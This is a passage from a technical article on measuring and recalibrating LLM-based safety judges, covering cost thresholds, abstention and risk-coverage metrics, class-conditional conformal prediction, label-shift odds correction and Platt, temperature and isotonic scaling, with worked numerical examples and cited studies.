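| Scores flagged | $\lambda=3$ | $\lambda=10$ | $\lambda=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 550 | 1,550 |
| 0.40 and above | 236 | 474 | 1,154 |
| 0.05 and above | 476 | 609 | 989 |

With $\lambda=3$, the threshold is 0.25, so a judge using the raw scores would flag the 0.40 group, for a total loss of 236. Only 16% of that group breaks the rule, so a calibrated judge would pass it, and the total loss would be 200. Precision over all flags would not reveal the mistake, because it averages this group with one worth flagging and comes to 33%, which is still above 25%.

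Miscalibration leads to worse decisions only when it puts a group on the wrong side of the threshold. This happens to the 0.40 group when $\lambda$ is between 1.5 and 5.25, and to the 0.95 group when $\lambda$ is between about 0.05 and 1. At $\lambda=10$ or 30, the raw scores lead to the same decisions as calibrated ones. A team that knows $\lambda$ only roughly can check a range of values. Flores and colleagues propose a version of the Brier score for this, which averages the loss over a chosen range of thresholds instead of all of them.

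Calibration matters less if the team can review only a fixed number of outputs. If that number is 200, the team should read the 200 outputs with the highest scores, whatever those scores are, and it will find 66 violations. Flores and colleagues recommend precision or recall among the top $K$ cases for such decisions, and the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve when $K$ is unknown.

For a judge that gives only verdicts, the same reasoning shows whether to act on its flags at all. Flagging beats never flagging if precision exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$, or equivalently if

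$$\lambda > \frac{f(1-\pi)}{r\pi}.$$

If 1% of outputs are violations, the error rates in Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark imply that OLMo-2-7B would catch 46 of the 100 violations in 10,000 outputs and raise about 970 false alarms. Using it is therefore better than never flagging only if missing a violation is more than about 21 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

Hu concludes that OLMo is the preferred model when at most 5% of content is harmful, but that comparison leaves out the option of never flagging. At a 1% violation rate, OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen2.5-32B only when $\lambda$ is below about 19, and at those values never flagging has a lower expected loss than either model. On these estimates, OLMo is never the best choice, although the margins are small enough that sampling error could change that result. GPT-4.1 mini, which Hu tested for reference, had a false-alarm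 rate of 5.7% and missed 24.9% of harmful items. Its flags would be worth acting on if a miss were more than about 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

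## Testing whether abstention catches the violations

A judge can abstain when its verdict is uncertain and pass the output to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs the judge still decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those outputs. When violations are rare, selective risk can fall as coverage falls even if the judge misses every violation among the outputs it still decides. People who see selective risk fall quickly usually conclude that abstention works, so they can overlook these misses.

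### Building the risk-coverage curve

The team needs labelled outputs with a confidence for each verdict. At a threshold $\tau$, the judge keeps the verdicts with a confidence of at least $\tau$ and abstains on the rest, so

$$\text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{wrong verdicts with confidence} \ge \tau}{\text{all verdicts with confidence} \ge \tau}.$$

The risk-coverage curve plots this against coverage at every threshold. In the worked example, verdict confidence takes only three values, so the curve has three points. The table assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

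| Lowest confidence kept | Coverage | Selective risk | Violations the judge decides | Violations missed | Share of decided violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100% | 1% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 0.85% | 84 | 34 | 40% |
| 0.998 | 95% | 0.2% | 19 | 19 | 100% |

At full coverage, the judge has the same error rate as one that never flags anything. Sending 5% of outputs to people cuts that rate to a fifth of its original value. Over the same steps, the judge's selective risk on violations (its error rate on the violations it still decides) falls from 50% to 40% and then jumps to 100%, while the number of missed violations falls steadily.

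These results are consistent because they use different denominators. Selective risk divides errors by all the outputs the judge decides, nearly all of which are harmless, while the last column divides misses by only the violations it decides. At 95% coverage the judge passes every output it decides, so it misses all 19 violations among them, but the other 81 were sent to people.

A deployer mainly needs to know the share of violations missed, but also the number of reviews and the number of false alarms the judge still raises by itself. With 0, 100 and 500 reviews, the share missed is 50%, 34% and 19%, and the judge raises 50, 50 and 0 false alarms. Real reviewers will miss some violations too. If they recognise 90% of the violations they see, 95% coverage leaves about 27 undetected instead of 19.

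The 300 outputs scored 0.05 and the 100 scored 0.95 have the same verdict confidence, so a threshold keeps all 400 or none. A team with time for exactly 300 reviews would have to review only some of the 400. Selective risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 0.9% depending on which ones it reviewed, and would be about 0.5% on average if it chose among them at random.

### The area under the curve

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) recommended it in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* as the main measure of how well a classifier's confidence identifies its errors. It combines accuracy with the ranking of errors, so a method can't score well merely by making the classifier worse in ways that are easy to detect.

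AURC weights errors more heavily the more confident the verdict. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that it equals the average loss with each case weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of cases with the same or lower confidence. This weight grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1. Among 10,000 outputs, an error on the most confident verdict counts about 14 times as much as an error on a verdict of median confidence.

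AURC is sensitive to ties. The formula that Zhou and colleagues start from keeps tied cases together and gives 0.0023 for the worked example. Their faster version uses each case's rank, so the software must put tied cases in some order. A random order gives 0.0022. Listing the wrong verdicts first within each tied group would give about 0.014, and listing them last would give about 0.0002. A data set sorted by label could easily produce such an ordering, so teams should shuffle the outputs or handle ties explicitly.

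Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC can improve when a classifier gets worse. They compared two confidence measures on a standard set of images. One had higher accuracy and ranked errors better, but its AURC was worse because of a few highly confident mistakes. The images behind those mistakes were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may amplify errors in the labels. Some of them, with Jaeger, had earlier recommended AURC.

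Their replacement uses generalised risk, which divides the wrong verdicts that the judge keeps by all outputs, including those it passes to people. The area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) averages this over all coverages. If $a$ is the judge's accuracy and $A$ the probability that a random correct verdict has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half, then

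$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-A)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2.$$

AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays fixed. An error at the top of the ranking counts only twice as much as one in the middle. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence measures on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three measures on five of the six.

In the worked example, $a$ is 0.99 and $A$ is 0.884, which gives an AUGRC of about 0.0012. A judge that never flags and has the same confidence in every verdict has an $A$ of 0.5 and an AUGRC of about 0.005. Both AUGRCs are tiny because only 1% of verdicts are wrong. At that accuracy, the best possible AUGRC is 0.00005 and the worst is just under 0.01, so a team needs to compare the result with this range rather than the general maximum of 0.5.

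The better result is also weak evidence about useful operating points. About three quarters of the worked example's AUGRC comes from coverages below 95%, where people would review more than 500 outputs. The 50 false alarms account for an eighth of the total.

A judge that never flags a violation can even get a better AUGRC than one that does. Suppose the judge labels every output "compliant" and uses 1 minus the violation score as its confidence. It then sends the riskiest outputs to people first. Its AUGRC falls to 0.0011, slightly better than the original judge's, even though it misses all 100 violations when it doesn't abstain.

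Traub and colleagues note that plain error rates suit unbalanced classes poorly, but AUGRC can use other losses. A team could count only missed violations as errors and divide the result by the violation rate. The judge in the worked example then scores 0.105, meaning it misses 10.5% of violations on average over all coverages, compared with 50% for the constant never-flag judge. A judge that flags everything would score a perfect 0, so the team would also have to report false alarms.

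Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence scores rank errors well. For all six general-purpose models that Hu tested, stated confidence was better calibrated (lower ECE), but token probabilities ranked errors better (lower AURC).

### Choosing which outputs to send to people

Verdict confidence is the same for a probable violation as for an equally probable non-violation. A team can instead choose a band of violation scores to review, automatically passing cases below it and blocking cases above it. The table compares several bands in the worked example.

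| Scores sent to people | Reviews | Violations missed | False alarms left | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 50 | 1.00% |
| 0.40 | 100 | 34 | 50 | 0.85% |
| 0.40 and 0.95 | 200 | 34 | 0 | 0.35% |
| 0.05 and 0.40 | 400 | 19 | 50 | 0.72% |
| 0.05, 0.40 and 0.95 | 500 | 19 | 0 | 0.20% |

A threshold on verdict confidence can produce only the first, second and last rows. Reviewing the cases scored 0.05 and 0.40 misses 15 fewer violations than reviewing those scored 0.40 and 0.95, but has twice the selective risk because the false alarms remain. A team that chose the option with the lower selective risk would therefore miss more violations.

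The right band depends on costs. As in the previous section, let a miss cost as much as $\lambda$ false alarms. If a review costs as much as $c$ false alarms, it is the cheapest choice for an output with a calibrated score $s$ when

$$\frac{c}{\lambda} < s < 1-c.$$

If misses and false alarms are equally bad, this band is symmetric around 0.5, and abstaining within it gives the same decisions as abstaining when verdict confidence is low. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm and a review is one-fifth as bad as a false alarm, the band runs from 0.02 to 0.8, so people should review even outputs that the judge rates as 97% likely to comply.

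Miscalibration can keep outputs out of the abstention band. The judge would automatically block the 100 outputs it scored 0.95, because that score is above the band's upper limit of 0.8. Only half of them are violations, so a calibrated score would be 0.5, which is inside the band. Reviewing them would add a loss of 20 and avoid 50 false alarms.

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two common rules for choosing which comments human moderators review. One rule sent reviewers the comments with the highest toxicity scores $s$. The other sent those with the largest $s(1-s)$, which ranks comments from the least confident verdict to the most. The models were trained on Wikipedia discussions and tested on comments from news sites, about 2.5% of which were toxic. The uncertainty rule did consistently better,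 although the researchers say that the best rule depends on how toxicity is distributed and how much people can review.

Kivlichan and colleagues measure, among other things, the combined accuracy of the judge and reviewers. If people review a share $\alpha$ of outputs and the judge was wrong on a share $e$ of those, the combined accuracy is the judge's accuracy plus $\alpha e$. With 100 reviews in the worked example, people following the uncertainty rule review the outputs scored 0.40, and combined accuracy reaches 99.16%. Reviewing the outputs scored 0.95 instead raises it to 99.50%, because half of those verdicts are wrong, but leaves 50 missed violations rather than 34. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that combined accuracy can look too good for models biased towards the common class, and they prefer a version based on the area under the ROC or precision-recall curve.

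### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to decide when a single verdict is safe enough. For each new output, it produces a list of plausible labels, which can contain "violation", "compliant", both or neither. The ordinary method has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ labelled outputs, compute 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the true label. This is $1-s$ for a violation and $s$ for a compliant output.
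2. Sort these values and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the limit $q$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable error rate.
3. For a new output, list "violation" if $1-s \le q$ and "compliant" if $s \le q$.

If the new outputs come from the same source as the labelled ones, the list contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Researchers also call this probability "coverage", so we call it "label coverage" to distinguish it from the share of outputs the judge decides.

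The guarantee applies only to average coverage over all outputs. With a target of 90%, the limit in the worked example is 0.002. The 9,500 lowest-scoring outputs get a list containing only "compliant", and the other 500 get an empty list. Label coverage is 94.8% overall but 0% on violations. Exact recalibration would not change these results, because the lowest-scoring group is already calibrated.

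Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, explain how large the shortfall can be. If overall label coverage exactly meets the target, then

$$\text{shortfall on violations} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\text{surplus on compliant outputs},$$

where $\pi$ is the violation rate. At a 1% violation rate the factor is 99. A method can therefore meet a 90% target by covering 90.9% of compliant outputs and no violations at all.

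They tested this on four sets of chemical compounds with a 90% target. The class-conditional method in the last column computes a separate limit for each true label.

| Data set | Share of rarer class | Label coverage of rarer class, ordinary | Class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme inhibition | 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Entry into the brain | 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% |
| Cell stress response | 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% |
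| Toxicity in clinical trials | 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% |

The percentages in the last row are imprecise because each test included only about 28 compounds of the rarer class. On the brain data, the ordinary method gave a single label for 95% of compounds, and 89.7% of those labels were correct. For the rarer class, only 58.4% were correct. The class-conditional method raised this to 88.8%. The shortfall for the rarer class also appeared with two other kinds of model, so it isn't specific to one way of representing compounds.

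For a judge, the class-conditional method sorts the labelled violations and the labelled compliant outputs separately, which gives each group its own guarantee and allows different targets. In the worked example, with targets of 80% for violations and 99% for compliant outputs, outputs scored 0.05 or 0.40 get both labels. People review those 400 outputs. The judge blocks the 100 scored 0.95 and passes the rest, missing 19 violations.

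A target of 90% for violations requires far more review. The limit must now include some of the 19 violations in the lowest group, and the judge gives all 9,500 outputs in that group the same score, so people would have to review 9,900 of the 10,000 outputs. A judge with finer scores might need fewer reviews, but no guarantee can separate violations from other outputs that receive the same score.

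### The benchmark on 15 data sets

The largest recent comparison is the benchmark in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, July 2026). It tested models on 15 data sets, including credit card fraud, hospital readmissions and truck failures, where the rarer class made up between 0.17% and 30% of cases. Seven kinds of model, three ways of adjusting probabilities and ten random splits of each data set gave 3,150 runs. The system sent a case to a person if its list of possible labels contained both labels or neither.

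| Method, 90% target | Label coverage of rarer class | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Class-conditional | 92.2% | 38.3% |

The class-conditional method achieves its intended coverage of failures but requires three times as much review. On the truck data, where 1.7% of cases were failures, the ordinary method covered only 0.8% of failures with gradient-boosted models (ensembles of decision trees). The class-conditional method covered 89.8%, and the version with abstention sent about a third of all cases to technicians.

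The ordinary method's label coverage of 30.5% leaves 69.5% of the rare cases uncovered, but some of those may still have gone to a person, because an empty list counts as a failure of label coverage and is sent for review. In the worked example, the ordinary method has no label coverage on violations, yet 81 of the 100 reach a reviewer. The average list lengths in the benchmark imply that about 4% of the ordinary method's lists were empty, and these could include a large part of a rare class. A deployer needs to know the share of violations whose list contains only "compliant", because those pass without review.

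The benchmark's costs also depend on the cost assigned to human review. One variant sent 71.9% of cases to people and had an average cost of 0.021 per case, on a scale where a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 10. A review must therefore cost less than about 0.03 on that scale.

Singh and colleagues calculate the break-even price of a review by dividing the reduction in error costs by the share of cases sent to people. In the worked example with the same costs, the best policy without abstention costs 474. Reviewing the upper three groups takes 500 reviews and lowers the error cost to 190, so it saves money if a review costs less than about 0.57 times as much as a false alarm. This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In the benchmark, abstention still saved money as long as reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time.

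### How many labelled violations the guarantee needs

With $n_1$ labelled violations, the limit is the value at position $\lceil (n_1+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. That position exists only if $n_1 \ge (1-\alpha)/\alpha$. With fewer violations, every list has to include "violation".

| Target for violations | Labelled violations needed | Expected random labels at a 1% violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 900 |
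| 95% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 9,900 |

These are bare minimums. The guarantee is an average over all the labelled sets a team might have drawn, and a particular small set can give a poor limit. With 9 violations and a 90% target, there is a 5% chance that true label coverage on violations is below about 72%. With 100 violations, the corresponding figure is about 85%. (Both assume that scores have no ties.)

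The violation rate in the labelled set doesn't matter, because the method uses only violations to set the limit for violations. An enriched benchmark can therefore be used, but as with recall, if it contains only violations that the judge flagged, the limit will let subtler ones pass.

### Judges that limit their own error rate

A team may prefer a direct limit on wrong verdicts to a list of labels. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a method that abstains on some cases, then builds lists of labels with a limited risk for the rest. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies an error limit to a language-model judge that checks whether answers to factual questions are correct.

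Their judge first gives a verdict from its own knowledge. If its token probabilities indicate too much uncertainty, it searches the web and tries again with the results. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. To set the two uncertainty thresholds, the researchers use labelled cases to count how many verdicts a pair of thresholds would accept ($m$) and how many of those are wrong ($w$). An exact binomial calculation then gives an upper bound on the true error rate. For 95% confidence, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters $w+1$ and $m-w$. The method chooses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound below the chosen limit.

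The proof applies when the pair is fixed in advance and the labelled cases are drawn independently from the same source as the new ones. Searching many pairs weakens the guarantee, because some will pass by luck. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a stricter version that corrects for the search.

The tests covered four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of 2,000 questions answered by two models. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations. Judges often abstained much less when they could search the web. With a 20% limit, web search raised the share of cases one judge decided from 7% to 82% on a set of real search queries. With a stricter limit of 5%, no judge decided more than 21% of cases, and many decided almost none.

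When violations are rare, the limit is instead too easy to meet. Suppose a team labels 1,000 random outputs from the worked example and finds 10 wrong verdicts. The upper bound on the error rate is then 1.7%. A judge with a 2% limit could decide every case without abstaining and still miss half of the violations, and a judge that never flags anything would meet the limit on the same evidence.

An overall limit does imply something about violations, but only if it is very strict. If at most a share $\alpha$ of accepted verdicts are wrong, then

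$$\text{share of all violations missed} \le \frac{\alpha\times\text{coverage}}{\pi}.$$

At a 1% violation rate and full coverage, a judge could miss every violation and still meet a 5% error limit, because its error rate would be only 1%. To guarantee that the judge misses at most 20% of violations, the limit has to be 0.2%. Showing with 95% confidence that the judge meets this limit takes about 1,500 accepted verdicts with no errors.

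The team can test this more directly by applying the same binomial bound to violations alone. It fixes its abstention rule, takes a representative set of labelled violations and counts those the judge would pass without review. If the 100 violations in the worked example are representative, the judge passes 19 of them at 95% coverage, and the upper bound on the share it passes is about 27%. To promise that this share is at most 10%, the team would need at least 29 labelled violations, with the judge passing none of them without review.

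## Adjusting scores to the deployed violation rate and testing the adjustment

A badly calibrated judge can still be useful if a team adjusts its scores to match observed violation rates. The labels for this often come from a benchmark with about as many violations as compliant cases, because violations are rare in real traffic. Scores that match the benchmark won't match the traffic unless the team corrects for the difference in violation rates.

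### The same judge at different violation rates

The table extends the earlier comparison of violation rates to all four scores in the worked example. It shows the share of outputs at each score that break the rule, assuming the judge's scores for violating outputs and for compliant outputs are each distributed as before.

| Overall violation rate | Scored 0.002 | Scored 0.05 | Scored 0.40 | Scored 0.95 | ECE |
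|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 84% | 95% | 99% | 0.221 |
| 10% | 2.2% | 37% | 68% | 92% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 5% | 16% | 50% | 0.007 |
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 9% | 0.011 |

On the balanced benchmark, the ECE is about 0.22, more than thirty times its value at a 1% violation rate. All four scores are too low there, so a team that fitted new scores to the benchmark would raise all of them, including the two that are already too high for real traffic.

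*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this weakness by changing the mix of labels used to recalibrate a judge. Mapping scores to outcomes was less robust to the change than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses only the judge's error rates on each kind of case.

### Correcting the odds

The correction is simplest in terms of odds, the number of violations for each compliant output. By Bayes' rule, the odds among outputs with score $s$ are

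$$\frac{P(\text{violation}\mid s)}{P(\text{compliant}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid \text{violation})}{P(s\mid \text{compliant})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right depends only on how the judge scores each kind of output. If that stays the same, only the second factor differs between the benchmark, with violation rate $\pi_B$, and the deployed system, with violation rate $\pi_D$. Therefore

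$$\text{deployed odds} = \text{benchmark odds}\times\frac{\pi_D/(1-\pi_D)}{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}.$$

For a balanced benchmark and a deployed violation rate of 1%, the multiplier is 1/99. The outputs scored 0.95 have benchmark odds of 99, which become 1, a probability of 50%. Those scored 0.40 have a benchmark violation rate of 95%, or odds of about 18.9, which become 0.19, a probability of 16%. Both results match the worked example. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proves that the same rule holds for score bins.

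The benchmark odds must come from counted violations, not from the judge's own scores. Applying the multiplier directly to the raw scores would give 16% instead of 50% for a score of 0.95, and 0.7% instead of 16% for a score of 0.40. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, simulated the same mistake with models trained on artificially balanced data. For an event with a real rate of 2.1%, the odds correction was exact when the model's probabilities were right for the balanced data. When those probabilities were too extreme, the corrected ones had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 percentage points. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) also notes that overconfident scores need calibrating before they are adjusted.

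Small benchmarks also make the corrected probability unreliable. With 100 violations and 100 compliant cases, about 50 violations would score 0.95, but on average only 0.5 compliant cases would. There is a 60% chance that no compliant case would get that score, and the corrected probability would then be 100%. With one such case it would be 34%, and with two it would be 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas's upper limit on the error after correction grows in proportion to the ratio of the benchmark odds of a violation to the deployed odds, here 99. A benchmark therefore needs many compliant cases as well as many violations.

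The team also has to know the deployed violation rate. The earlier interval from 1,000 random labels was 0.5% to 1.8%, so the corrected score for the top group could range from about a third to two thirds.

### When the benchmark cases look different

The correction assumes that violations and compliant outputs each look the same in the labeled data and in deployment, and that only their proportions may change. Statisticians call this label shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of diagnosing a disease in a region where it is more common but causes the same symptoms.

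A benchmark with too many blatant violations breaks this assumption. Suppose the judge scored 90% of the benchmark's violations at 0.95, 6% at 0.40, 3% at 0.05 and 1% at 0.002, while the scores for real violations and all compliant outputs stayed as in the worked example.

| Violation score | Corrected score | True violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 6.7% | 16% |
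| 0.95 | 64% | 50% |

The corrected scores overstate the risk of flagged outputs and understate the risk of all others, which include the violations the judge missed. Unusual compliant cases also distort the corrected scores. If the benchmark's compliant cases were harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and the judge gave 5% of them a score of 0.95 rather than 0.5% of them, the corrected score for the top group would be 9% instead of 50%.

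A team can partly check the correction without new labels, because the corrected scores over real traffic should average to the violation rate used in the correction. In the table they add up to about 75 violations instead of 100, so something must be wrong. Passing the check proves little, however. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new kind of case from unlabelled examples alone. This limit is serious for the deployments that *CorrectGuard* considers, where people cannot inspect the inputs.

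Afrin and Shihab also tested a method that estimates the new class proportions from unlabelled scores and then corrects the probabilities. On data built to satisfy the label-shift assumption, it improved the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while correcting with the true proportions improved it to 0.173. When a judge moved between real tasks, the corrected probabilities had a worse Brier score than the raw scores in 49% of cases, so the tasks evidently differed in more than their class proportions.

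A team can relax the assumption by correcting each type of output separately. *Calibration for Stratified Classification Models* (Zuo, 2017) multiplies the likelihood ratio within each group by that group's own odds. Suppose outputs in one language break the rule 2% of the time and outputs in another 0.5%, and the likelihood ratio at a score of 0.95 is 99 in both. The corrected scores are 67% and 33%. This works for groups the team can recognise in new outputs, such as languages or topics. It can't separate blatant violations from subtle ones, because nobody knows in advance which outputs are violations.

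### Three ways to fit new scores

A team with labels from real traffic can fit the new scores directly, without an odds correction. The two simplest methods adjust the score's log-odds, $\text{logit}(s)=\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and convert the result back to a probability with the function $\sigma$.

**Temperature scaling** fits one number, $T$, and replaces the score by

$$\sigma\left(\frac{\text{logit}(s)}{T}\right).$$

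**Platt scaling** fits a slope and a constant:

$$\sigma\left(a\,\text{logit}(s)+b\right).$$

**Isotonic regression**, introduced earlier for splitting the Brier score, fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises.

No single temperature can fix the worked example. The two lowest groups are already right, so they need a temperature of exactly 1. Lowering 0.95 to 0.50 requires an infinite temperature, which would set every score to 0.50. Lowering 0.40 to 0.16 requires a temperature of about 0.24, which would make 0.95 more extreme. The temperature that minimizes log loss is 1.11, which barely changes the scores.

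Platt scaling has two parameters, so it can match the true violation rates of two groups. A line that leaves 0.002 unchanged and lowers 0.95 to 0.50 gives 9% for the 0.40 group (the true rate is 16%) and 1.8% for the 0.05 group (the true rate is 5%). Fitting the line to all 10,000 outputs by minimizing log loss spreads the errors more evenly.

| Violation score | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression (observed rate) |
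|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 6.6% | 2.4% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 41% | 12% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 56% | 50% |
| Brier miscalibration | 0.0025 | 0.00007 | 0 |

Platt scaling removes about 97% of the raw scores' miscalibration of 0.0026, while temperature scaling removes only 3%. Isotonic regression looks perfect in the table because it is tested on the same labels it was fitted to.

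Fitting on a balanced benchmark and skipping the odds correction would be much worse. The best temperature on the balanced version of the worked example is about 3.6, which raises a score of 0.002 to 0.15. In real traffic, the lowest group would then appear to contain about 1,400 violations instead of 19. Hu's temperatures were also fitted on balanced sets, so they carry the same risk.

Platt scaling makes the odds correction easy, because multiplying the odds by 1/99 is the same as adding $\ln(1/99)$, about −4.6, to $b$. Temperature scaling has no constant to adjust. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration* found that calibrating with an added constant before estimating the new class proportions worked better than two leading alternatives.

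Panchenko and colleagues suggest fitting a separate map for each predicted class. In the worked example, using a very high temperature only for flagged outputs would lower the score of 0.95 to about 0.50 without changing the scores of other outputs, but the score of 0.40 would still be wrong.

### How many violations each method needs

Temperature scaling needs the fewest violations because it fits only one number, but in the worked example, more labels can't remove its errors. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) gives the usual advice that isotonic regression works well with enough data but overfits small samples, so Platt scaling is safer when labels are scarce.

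Simulations by Phelps and colleagues suggest how much data is enough when events are rare. The table shows the results for a model whose probabilities were too extreme, a common fault in judges. Phelps and colleagues fitted each method to cases with the natural event rate and measured its typical error against the true probabilities.

| Event rate | Events used for fitting | Platt scaling error (points) | Isotonic regression error (points) |
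|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | about 220 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.22% | about 2,200 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2.1% | about 2,100 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 2.1% | about 21,000 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 11% | about 11,000 | 0.88 | 0.65 |

Platt scaling was better with a few hundred events, and isotonic regression was clearly better only with more than ten thousand. Extra data hardly helped Platt scaling, because its remaining error came from the shape of the curve it fits. The number of events at which isotonic regression becomes better could differ for judges with other kinds of error. On these results, a team with 100 violations, as in the worked example, should start with Platt scaling.

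Some teams apply Platt scaling to the probability instead of its log-odds. In the same simulation at a 2.1% event rate, this raised the error from 0.31 to 0.75 points. Phelps and colleagues generally recommend fitting a smooth, flexible curve to the log-odds, which reduced the error to 0.12 points with about 2,100 events. With about 220 events, the curve was no better than ordinary Platt scaling on log-odds.

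Other comparisons disagree about the best method:

- *NEXUS* (2026), a safety monitor for AI agents, uses Platt scaling because it was more stable on a small labelled set, although isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score.
- *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) found isotonic regression better than Platt scaling with severe imbalance and only tens of labels. It used the calibrated scores to estimate a classifier's performance, so the result may not apply to the scores themselves.
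- *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) found isotonic regression best for four of five models that predict which customers will leave a telecoms company. Temperature scaling failed because the models' scores clustered at two extremes.
- *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found little difference between Platt scaling and isotonic regression on larger data sets, but temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

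None of the methods can give a precise estimate when the sample contains few violations. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs with 10 violations, the approximate 95% interval for Platt scaling's adjusted top score would run from about 30% to 80%. This is only slightly narrower than the interval estimated from the ten or so outputs scored 0.95 alone.

### Evidence from recalibrated judges

The closest published test to one of a safety rule is *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, August 2026). It examines whether judges can assess promotions for crypto investments against two British regulatory principles. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading", and the other requires firms to deliver good outcomes for customers. The main judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

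The judge's raw ECE was between 0.22 and 0.27. Sarkar fitted Platt scaling to 20 scenarios and tested it on the other 80, excluding cases where the judge returned unreadable answers. The ECE fell to 0.04 for the first principle and 0.10 for the second.

This shows that a few labels can correct much of a judge's overconfidence on similar cases. But the published accuracy and F1 scores imply that about half of the test scenarios broke the principles. If only 1% of real promotions did, a score of 0.9 that was calibrated on this set would mean a violation probability of about 8%. The scenarios were also synthetic, and the same model wrote and judged them.

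Two other results from the study show how recalibration can fail. One simpler method gave nearly all scenarios a score between 0.476 and 0.522, and Platt scaling fitted those scores with a slope of about −773, which reversed their order. A team should reject any fit with a negative slope. For the principle on customer outcomes, adding reassuring phrases to bad promotions reduced the main judge's accuracy from 74% to 27%, and a map fitted to ordinary promotions cannot correct for this drop.

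Afrin and Shihab ran a larger study that tested transfer between tasks directly. Eight small judges estimated whether answers were correct on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. The researchers fitted each method on one task and tested it on another, then compared the results with those from using 16 labels from the new task.

| Method | Labels from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers where it got worse |
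|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling | another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression | another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Using 16 labels from the new task worked better than reusing a calibration map fitted on another task, including for stronger judges. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score by 0.052 on average, while using 16 labels from the new task improved it by the same amount. Platt scaling probably transfers worse than temperature scaling because its constant term carries over the old task's success rate.

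Sixteen random labels would be too few for a safety rule. At a 1% violation rate, there is an 85% chance that they include no violations, and Platt scaling would then push every score towards 0. None of these judge studies recalibrated scores on traffic with such a low violation rate, so the evidence for rare violations comes mainly from simulations and other fields.

### Retesting the new scores

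The team needs to test the new scores on outputs that were not used to fit them, and those outputs must include violations. Suppose the team randomly splits the 200 outputs scored 0.40 or 0.95 in half. In the first half, 7 of the 50 outputs scored 0.40 are violations, as are 27 of the 50 outputs scored 0.95, so 0.40 becomes 0.14 and 0.95 becomes 0.54. Testing these new scores on the second half gives the following results.

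| Old score | New score | Held-out outputs | Violations | Observed rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.14 | 50 | 9 | 18% (9% to 31%) |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 50 | 23 | 46% (32% to 61%) |

The adjustment moves both scores from outside their intervals to inside them. It also reduces the largest gap in any band, which is the error measure in *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge*, from 0.49 to 0.08.

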